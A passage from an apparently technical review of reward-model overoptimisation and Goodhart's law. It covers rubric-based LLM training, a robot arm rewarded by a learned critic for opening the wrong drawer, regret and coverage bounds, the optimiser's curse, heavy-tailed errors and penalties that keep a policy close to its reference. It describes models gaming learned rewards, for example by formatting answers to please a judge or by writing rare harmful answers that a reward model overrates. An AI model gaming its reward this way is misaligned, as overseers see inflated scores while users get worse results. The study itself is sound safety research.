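The declines are modest in medicine and severe in science. Yang and colleagues blame criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer says. The test questions came from outside the training set, so poor generalisation may have contributed, but the training judge's scores for the same answers kept rising.

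Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's late gold scores were 30.1% on medicine and 57.4% on science. The peaks hardly changed. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

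### Robots and the wrong drawer

A rising success rate can also hide a decline in V. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that takes eight video frames and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. The simulator recorded the position of every drawer, so the researchers could check what had happened without a second learned model. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion. They then ran the trained policies on a physical robot.

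The table gives the percentage of attempts that opened the right drawer and the percentage that failed by opening the wrong one.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Actual task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

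An engineer who tracked only the first outcome would conclude that training against Robometer had worked. Whether V rose depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1 and opening neither drawer is worth 0, training against Robometer lowered V in simulation if opening the wrong drawer is worth less than about −0.94, and on the physical robot if it is worth less than about −0.42. In a kitchen, opening the wrong drawer might be worth close to 0, but it could be worth far less than −1 if the drawers held different medicines.

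As explained earlier, optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by e^(U/τ). Under weak pressure, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. About 69% of the starting policy's attempts opened neither drawer, and most of those scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training replaced attempts that opened neither drawer with both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

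This was hard to predict from Robometer's accuracy. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Luo and colleagues applied the rule to a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. A rule that predicts failures before training is more useful than a curve fitted afterwards, but someone must first think of the bad outcome and look for it among the starting policy's attempts.

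### When true utility does not fall

Errors in U don't always lead to a decline. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to V plus a constant. This proxy ranks the options exactly as V does, so no amount of selection does harm.

A proxy can also make ranking mistakes without causing a decline. In the proofs by Aouad and colleagues, each response's proxy score U is the expected value of V given all the comparisons. Averaged over possible datasets, any policy's expected U then equals its expected V. A policy allowed to move further from the reference policy never does worse on average, and the gain levels off. In that setting, a decline would mean that U was a worse estimate of V than the data allowed. Training a neural network on comparisons doesn't guarantee an estimate that good, especially for responses unlike those in the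 data.

V can also stay the same while U rises. Wahi reports that an automatic change to a system's prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to list all the possible curves for best-of-n and related methods. The paper's abstract describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable, but its main theorem allows four shapes as the pressure increases:

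- V rises throughout.
- V rises and then falls.
- V falls and then rises.
- V falls throughout.

In best-of-n, more draws shift weight towards the top of the proxy's ranking. They always help if V keeps increasing all the way up the ranking, but eventually hurt if V drops near the top.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true utility, which is too broad. A counterexample adds a fourth output to the earlier three-output example, with the highest proxy score, a true value of 1 and a probability of 0.0001, which is subtracted from C's. Expected V is then 0.74 for one draw, 0.84 for four, 0.47 for 100 and almost 1 for 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The list of four is complete for best-of-n if V changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Without that condition, an engineer who sees expected V start to fall as n grows can't be sure that it will keep falling, although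 few would run 100,000 draws to check.

The outcome also depends on the selection rule. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-n that penalises departures from the reference policy. Its performance, measured by win rate, never gets worse as n grows.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) counted how often V declines in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward function at random, made proxies by mixing it in different proportions with a second random function, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower under the strongest pressure than under some weaker pressure.

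Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and for any given reward function, expected reward increases steadily in one direction through it. If the directions for U and V are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising U raises both at first. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the direction along the face that raises U may lower V. This can happen at each new face, so V is more likely to decline under greater optimisation pressure and when the two directions are further apart.

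The 19.3% figure depends on the worlds and mixtures that the researchers chose, and none of the proxies was learned from data, so it doesn't estimate how often a real reward model will fail. But the result does show that a decline can happen without a neural network or unfamiliar inputs, because these proxies were defined exactly for every state.

### What gold scores leave out

In most of the language-model experiments, the stand-in for V is a learned model, called the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. This setup still does not measure the gap between judgements and values.

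One of Gao's examples shows how far a gold score can be from the truth. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a statement that potholes let water in and damage vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Averaging gold scores over many questions reduces the noise in individual results, but it doesn't remove the gold model's consistent errors.

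Such mistakes can distort the curves in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same outputs, V may fall while the gold score rises. If optimised outputs are unlike the gold model's training data, the gold model may underrate them and show a decline that isn't real. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but its accuracy on an optimised policy's stories is unknown. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a gold judge would shift the whole curve and couldn't bend it downwards, but they accept that a bias that changes with the policy could.

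Human raters avoid this problem, though using them has drawbacks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised a series of policies to different degrees against an early version of its reward model and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is the best evidence here that the decline in gold scores reflects something people notice, although it comes from one task and one early reward model.

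Human ratings still measure the labellers' judgement rather than quality itself. If a policy learned to write summaries that misled the labellers, their ratings would rise with the proxy and researchers would record an improvement. The drawer experiment avoids this problem because the simulator gives the drawer's actual position, but researchers can seldom measure the quality of a summary or a piece of medical advice so directly.

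## Why low average error does not prevent large losses

Even if researchers could check a reward model against V itself on thousands of fresh examples, and found a very small average error, that would not limit how much true utility an optimiser could lose by using the model. Regret measures this loss as the true utility of the best available policy minus that of the chosen policy. A small error on every option limits regret, but a small average error does so only if the data also cover the options that matter.

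### Two guarantees

Take a single prompt with a fixed set of possible responses. Let y* be the response with the highest V and ŷ the response with the highest U. The regret from choosing ŷ splits into three parts:

V(y*) − V(ŷ) = [V(y*) − U(y*)] + [U(y*) − U(ŷ)] + [U(ŷ) − V(ŷ)]

The middle part is never positive, because ŷ has the highest U. If the error is at most ε in either direction for every response, the first and last parts are each at most ε, so regret is at most 2ε, however extensive the search.

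Testers see only a sample of responses, so they can't establish a limit that holds for every response. They can estimate the average size of the error under D, the distribution that produced the data. Call that average ε. For a policy π that gives response y with probability π(y), the coverage ratio C(π) is the largest value of π(y)/D(y) over all responses. It is large when the policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain. The average error under π is then

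Σ π(y)|X(y)| = Σ D(y) · [π(y)/D(y)] · |X(y)| ≤ C(π) · ε

Applying the same three-part split to policies instead of single responses gives

regret ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε

where π* is the best policy and π̂ is the policy with the highest expected U. Both ratios appear because U may underrate what the best policy does and overrate what the chosen policy does.

Suppose one worthless response has probability 0.0001 in the data and U scores it just above 1. U scores every other response correctly, and the best of them is worth 1. The average error is about 0.0001, yet the optimiser picks the worthless response and loses the full 1. The second guarantee allows this loss because, if the best response makes up a tenth of the data, the limit on regret is (10 + 10,000) × 0.0001, or 1.001. A test on 1,000 random responses would miss the bad one about 90% of the time.

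The second guarantee can also be far too cautious. In Gans's example with three outputs, the average error is 0.2 and the coverage ratios are about 2 and 50, so the guarantee limits regret only to about 10. The actual regret from choosing C is 0.5. The largest error is 0.28, so the first guarantee gives a much closer limit of 0.56.

### Coverage

Best-of-n sampling can return any given response at most n times as often as a single draw would, so the coverage ratio is at most n if the data came from the reference policy. With an average error of 0.01, expected U can exceed expected V by at most 0.04 after four draws. After 1,000 draws the limit is 10, which is useless if all values lie between 0 and 1.

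The idea that poor coverage amplifies prediction errors is older than reward models. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) traces it to work on dynamic programming and on reinforcement learning from fixed data, including papers by Munos from 2003 and 2007. Researchers in that field often call the ratio concentrability.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes an absolute version of this quantity, for one policy, from a relative version that compares two. If the chosen policy and the best policy give a response equally often, an error on that response affects both equally and cancels out of the regret. In the one-step case, the largest value of |π̂(y) − π*(y)|/D(y) can therefore replace the sum of the two ratios. This value is small if the two policies are nearly the same.

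A constant error also cancels, so *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) measures the error by its variance. Its bound on regret combines this variance with a coverage factor. If U and V are bounded, so is the variance, but the coverage factor can still be arbitrarily large.

A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret for any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model. To see why such a bound exists, suppose U scores a rare response at 1 and all others at 0.5, and the others really are worth 0.5. The rare response has probability 0.0001 in the data and might be worth 1 or 0, so U's average error is at most 0.0001 either way. An algorithm that picks the rare response loses 0.5 if it is worth 0, and one that avoids it loses 0.5 if it is worth 1. Choosing at random between picking and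 avoiding it still leaves an expected loss of at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

### Safe and unsafe training data

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, extend the analysis to sequences of actions. They rescale regret to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and measure average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. For a chosen error limit ε and regret limit L, they call a data distribution safe if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret below L. A single exception makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that reward model.

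Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every action in every situation some positive probability, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. But the ε they require is proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the data, and they show that this requirement is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. For a single prompt, it reduces to

ε < L × (probability of the rarest response) / √2

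A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about 10^−470. Keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below about 10^−471, which nobody could achieve or test.

In practice engineers reach some fixed test error and stop. For any fixed ε, Fluri and colleagues prove that a data distribution is unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least L whose actions together make up less than ε of the data. A bad reward model for this case is easy to construct:

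1. Start with the true reward function.
2. Raise the reward for everything the bad policy does to the highest true reward found anywhere.
3. Leave all other rewards as they are.

Each reward changes by at most the full range, and the changes affect a fraction of the data smaller than ε, so the average error stays below ε. The bad policy now receives the maximum reward at every step, which makes it optimal under the learned model.

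In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb. The training data contain many harmful answers with low scores, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score these rare answers highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the chatbot might then learn to write them.

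Adding examples of one odd style helps with that style, but there may be too many styles to cover. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two share an action, no data distribution is safe. With 200 harmful styles, for example, at least one must make up 0.5% or less of any dataset.

Penalising departures from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues show that a small enough error still guarantees a better policy than the reference, unless the reference is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But for a fixed error, the data are again unsafe if the actions of some worst possible policy are rare enough in them, because the learned reward for those actions can be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

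The KL penalty shows how little average error this takes. Suppose the reference policy, which also produced the data, gives a worthless response with probability p. Every other response is worth 1 and has the correct score. The optimal penalised policy gives the worthless response half the time if U scores it at

1 + τ log((1 − p)/p)

With τ = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, this score is 1.92, which adds less than 0.0002 to the average error. With p = 10^−8, the score is 2.84 and adds about 3 × 10^−8. The score needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while its weight in the average falls in proportion to p. Capping all scores at 1 would prevent this particular failure.

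Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for the usual training method, which learns from comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula and optimises with a KL penalty. The result requires only that, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. They expect this to hold for language models, which put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible responses.

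For training without a penalty, they also found an exact test of safety, which is whether the data distribution satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality in effect requires that one way of making a bad policy look optimal would add more than ε to the average error. Computing the inequalities requires the true reward function, so the test is useful only in toy problems.

These theorems establish that bad reward models exist within the error limit, but not that training will find one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems fair, although a strong search can find bad responses that a reward model overrates even if the model wasn't designed to deceive it. If there are a million rare, bad responses and the trained model happens to overrate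 one in 10,000, the search could find any of about a hundred. In a milder case of the same kind, Robometer overrated wrong-drawer attempts, which made up only 14% of the starting policy's attempts.

### What learning theory can promise

Statistical learning theory is the obvious place to look for a guarantee that training will avoid the worst case. Its classical theorems give conditions under which low error on training examples implies low error on new examples from the same distribution. They typically bound the error on new examples by the training error plus a term that grows with the complexity of the functions the learner can choose from and shrinks as the number of training examples increases.

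One measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the learner could reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. The added term is roughly the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. The smallest of Gao's proxies had 3 million parameters and was trained on 90,000 comparisons. If its VC dimension was about equal to its number of parameters, the added term would be nearly 6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem would put no useful limit on this proxy's error.

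Rademacher complexity is a finer measure of how well, on average, the available functions can fit random labels on the actual sample. But researchers have trained ordinary image networks to fit random labels almost perfectly, so this measure is also close to its maximum and the resulting bound again gives no useful guarantee.

Networks still do well on new examples when their training labels are real. The explanation must lie in their inductive bias, which classical theory leaves out when it counts every function the network could represent. Finding the best-fitting weights is also computationally intractable in general, yet gradient descent usually finds good ones. By the late 2010s, theorists had proved guarantees for some small networks, assuming that the function to be learned was smooth or that a clear margin separated the classes. Those networks were far simpler than a reward model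 built from a language model.

A complete theory of this kind would not solve the problem of coverage, because its guarantees concern new examples from the training distribution, and optimisation changes the distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves one error bound that assumes the distribution doesn't change and another for a method that gives more weight to training examples the current policy is more likely to produce. These weights are also coverage ratios, so they become very large where the data are sparse, and they can't correct for responses missing from the data.

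### The optimiser's curse

Errors can mislead an optimiser even if they follow no pattern. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision maker who has an unbiased estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high on average, because the choice favours options whose value was overestimated.

If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, this average rises to 1.54. For 100 options, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 between the highest and lowest draws. The distribution is symmetric, so half of that gap lies above the mean, and the highest estimate is about 2.5 too high on average. With a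 million options, it would be about 4.9 too high.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. With ŷ as the option with the highest estimate and y* as the best option,

U(ŷ) − V(ŷ) ≥ U(ŷ) − V(y*) ≥ U(y*) − V(y*)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than y*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than ŷ. Since y* doesn't depend on the errors and its estimate is unbiased, the last difference averages zero. The first difference, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

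Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler calculated it for three options with equally spaced true values, but a mistake in their simulation made it appear to shrink too fast. The table uses the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007).

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
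| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Disappointment is also smaller when the options share the same errors. If every estimate is too high or too low by the same amount, picking the highest doesn't favour options with larger errors.

### Disappointment without harm

Disappointment is U(ŷ) − V(ŷ), while regret is V(y*) − V(ŷ), and one can be large when the other is zero. If 100 options are equally good, the winner's estimate is 2.5 too high but regret is zero. In the table's second row, the decision maker picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses 1 or 2 when that happens, so regret averages between 0.27 and 0.54. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 1. Maximising U is the right policy in both cases, and the only mistake would be to treat the winning score as an accurate estimate of the option's value.

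*All I know is Goodhart* makes a more general case for maximising U. Suppose an agent knows U but knows nothing about its errors except that any pattern of errors is as likely as its mirror image, in which every overestimate becomes an equal underestimate and vice versa. The possible errors then cancel out, so the expected true utility of every policy equals its expected U. The agent can therefore do no better than maximise U, even though it knows U is probably wrong.

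This argument assumes that V is centred on U, given everything the agent knows, so extra uncertainty about an option doesn't lower its expected value. In Smith and Winkler's estimates, U is instead centred on V for each option, so a very high but noisy score is probably too high. When some scores are noisier than others, the agent may therefore do better to choose an option other than the one with the highest score.

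A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of those labels is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box contains.

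As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a view of the likely values formed before seeing the estimates. Suppose someone expects about 45 coins in a box, with a standard deviation of 5. The noise in the nine labels has a standard deviation of about 8.2, so Bayes' rule reduces the estimate of 60 to roughly 49, and the box labelled 50 becomes the better choice. With a prior standard deviation of 6, the revised estimate is just above 50, and the noisy box is still the better choice. When all estimates are equally noisy and share the same normal prior, the correction lowers the highest estimate but doesn't change which option ranks first.

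Ben-Haim asks where these probability distributions are supposed to come from. This is especially hard to answer for a reward model, because engineers would need to know how noisy each score is, and the noise is probably greatest for responses unlike the training data.

*All I know is Goodhart* also explains why errors may not be symmetric in real cases. Suppose V is the number of nails a factory makes and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. The mirror image of this error would make the true utility twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would consider a plausible goal for a factory. More generally, people who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe that maximising U would leave V lower than some default policy would. An agent that shares this belief should reject every candidate for V that contradicts it. The remaining candidates are not symmetric,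 so the policy with the highest U may no longer be the best choice.

One commenter objects that knowing one policy is bad helps little without some knowledge of how the errors are structured. The agent may switch to another policy that also has a very high U, and knowing that the first was bad may not help us judge the second.

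## Error tails and penalties for moving away from the data

How often the errors are extreme can decide whether harder selection is worthwhile. Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Among options with U = u, the expected true utility is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the two variances are equal, half of any score is true value on average, so an option that scores 10 has an expected V of 5. A higher score still means a better option on average.

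This happens because the tail of a normal distribution thins out very quickly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. An option would need an extraordinary error to reach a high total through X alone. The most likely way to reach one is through a moderately high V and a moderately high X together.

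### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. For example, an error might exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1. Doubling x then divides that probability by eight, however large x is.

The table below compares this error with a normal error that has the same mean (1.5) and variance (0.75). In both cases V is independent of the error and has a standard normal distribution, so its average is 0 before selection.

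| Lowest U accepted | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 56 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works well, but strong selection barely raises V. An error of 10 or more occurs once in a thousand options, while a V of 10 or more occurs about once in 10^23. Nearly every option that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error, and its V is close to that of an option picked at random.

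*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that expected V returns to its starting level as the threshold rises if the error is independent of V and has a fairly regular, heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's. The tail is heavy enough if the probability that the error exceeds x, divided by the probability that V exceeds x, grows faster than x. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit.

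The error's tail matters, but so does how it compares with the tail of the true value, V. If V has the heavier tail, extreme scores come mostly from extreme true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the case where both tails shrink like e^(−x^c). High scores then combine some true value and some error if c is above 1, but come almost entirely from one or the other if c is below 1.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for expected V returning to its starting level. When V and X are independent, selecting for high U never makes expected V lower than a random choice would.

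### The KL penalty as a safeguard

Engineers use the KL penalty to keep a policy close to outputs on which the reward model is fairly accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail completely if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Their construction has three steps:

1. Pick a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average U, and scale down all other outputs to make room.
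3. Increase t. The gain in average U stays at c or more, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the reference policy's scores follow the 1/x³ rule. Outputs scoring above 1,000 have a total probability of one in a billion and an average score of 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 to average U, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Raising the probability of outputs scoring above a million to 0.001% produces the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with the same variance, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise average U by at most about 0.5.

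Almost all of the new policy's outputs are ones the reference policy would have produced. If V is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can't change its average much, so the policy has a very high average U with little or no gain in true utility. The construction applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can produce any distribution over texts by choosing each token with suitable probabilities.

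This proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce them. A reinforcement learning algorithm can't reinforce an output it never samples, and it will probably not sample one with a probability of one in a billion. A search for extreme inputs could still find it.

For light-tailed errors, their theorem is favourable. If V and X are independent and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit as the penalty τ goes to zero. The reason is simple to show when the errors are normal or bounded. The penalised policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(U/τ), which equals e^(V/τ) · e^(X/τ). Because the weight splits into these two factors, V and X stay independent, and the policy favours high V as strongly as it would without error.

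That argument requires the error to be independent of V. So do the theorem for light tails and the two theorems about selection above a threshold, but not the result that a heavy-tailed score can be raised with little movement away from the data. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is always zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in that range, so the average V of the selected options levels off as the threshold rises. They give its limit as 0, but the correct value is 1, because options at the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to pass. With either limit, V stops rising even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V.

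Engineers could also cap the reward, since a bounded score has no heavy tail. Researchers who train game-playing programs often limit each reward to between −1 and 1 without much harm. But a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both exceeded the cap.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts, which they scored with Starling.

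The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and a single outlier could have indicated a heavy tail, but another statistical test was consistent with a light tail. The generated texts are the better guide because training doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

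Sampling can't reveal events much rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding adversarial inputs, to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, and Llama would write it with a probability of about 10^−582. Suppose a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. The printed calculation for this case contains sign slips, but the KL divergence is

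0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61) ≈ 13.35 nats

The average score rises by only 0.019 if Llama's average was 0.33, or by 0.026 if it was −0.33; the printed formula and result are inconsistent about the sign. With the same 13.35 nats, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million samples. The extreme input therefore adds very little to the average score for the nats it uses, which is the opposite of what a heavy tail would produce.

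These measurements are of U, because X can't be calculated without V, which nobody knows for these texts. A light-tailed U makes a light-tailed X likely, since otherwise extreme values of V and X would have to cancel. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and results from two models from 2024 or earlier can't establish how heavy the tails are in other models. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, still list measuring tails in real applications as future work.

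If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true utility depend on each other, for example because the features that produce large errors also make a response worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails. The drawer experiment supports the first explanation, at least for robots, because Robometer's score is a probability and can't take extreme values.

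### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify Goodhart effects by the correlation between U and V among the options with the highest U. They call the effect weak if this correlation approaches zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. Their results for independent errors cover the range between the normal and heavy-tailed cases.

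| True utility V | Error X | Effect of stronger selection on V |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises throughout, though its correlation with U slowly fades |
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then stays exactly level |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back towards its starting average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Rises, and U remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Rises, then falls |

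The correlation turns negative for power-law errors because options that need a larger error to pass the threshold tend to overshoot it by more. Among options that pass, one that needed an error of at least 10 exceeds the threshold by twice as much, on average, as one that needed 5. Options with lower V need larger errors, so those that pass tend to have higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule for early stopping from the case where V is bounded and the error follows a power law. If U and V have correlation ρ over all options, selection should go no further than roughly the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them. A correlation of 0.9 would allow selection down to the top 48%, and a correlation of 0.99 down to the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

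The rule is very sensitive to the assumed tails, so an engineer who knows only the correlation can't tell where to stop. In their example where V also follows a power law, the rule would stop at around the top one in 256, but V didn't start to fall until around the top one in 4 million. For a log-normal error, numerical calculations suggest that V rises, falls and then rises again, although the researchers haven't proved this.

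The outcome can be much worse if the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, but a thicker tail for worse options. Selection then favours the worst options, and expected V falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at every level of V would not reveal the problem.

The researchers also simulated a recommendation system that learned from its users' stated wishes, and those wishes drifted towards whatever the system had already shown them. The proxy underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true measure of satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

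Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, expected V at a high threshold u is approximately

u · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of U and V, so selection lowers V only if the two are already negatively correlated, which ordinary testing would reveal. A jointly normal model therefore can't produce the rise and fall seen in experiments, whatever the dependence between V and X.

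Their other case has an exponentially distributed V, whose lowest value is zero, and a power-law error that tends to be largest when V is small. Expected V goes to zero as selection becomes stronger, and it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. If the chance of an error above x shrinks like 1/x², doubling a high threshold divides expected V by 4, but if it shrinks like 1/x⁴, expected V is divided by 16. Tail thickness is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows which options have the large errors.

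*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this work that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the point of decline in advance. The claim about the point of decline fits the results well, since the stopping points differ so much. The claim about the default goes beyond the results, because the theorems assume particular distributions without showing which are common, and the reward models measured so far looked light-tailed. Dependence is the more likely source of trouble, and how often it is harmful is an empirical question.

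### Penalising probability ratios

The KL penalty is weak against rare outputs because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising an output's probability from a tiny p to a much larger q costs about q · log(q/p). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

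χ²(π, π_ref) = ½ (M(π) − 1)

Here M(π) is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over outputs drawn from π, whereas the coverage ratio in the previous section was the maximum. Raising a probability from p to q now adds a penalty of about q²/(2p). This penalty increases as the change moves further into the tail. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000, and the more extreme version, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, has one of about 50 million.

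The best policy under this penalty gives each output the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (U(y) − λ)/τ)

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with U, where the KL penalty's multiplier grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.1, the KL penalty allows a multiplier of up to about 22,000, and the chi-squared penalty allows at most 11.

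In the previous section, a worthless response with probability 0.0001 and a score of 1.92 made up half of a policy's outputs under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same τ, the policy would choose it 0.1% of the time. The response would need a score of about 501 to appear half the time.

### Why the chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee

This penalty has a closer connection to the reward model's accuracy than its steepness suggests. Let ε² be the average squared error over the reference policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under any policy π is at most ε√M(π). That quantity is never more than τM(π)/2 + ε²/(2τ), so

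expected V ≥ expected U − τM(π)/2 − ε²/(2τ)

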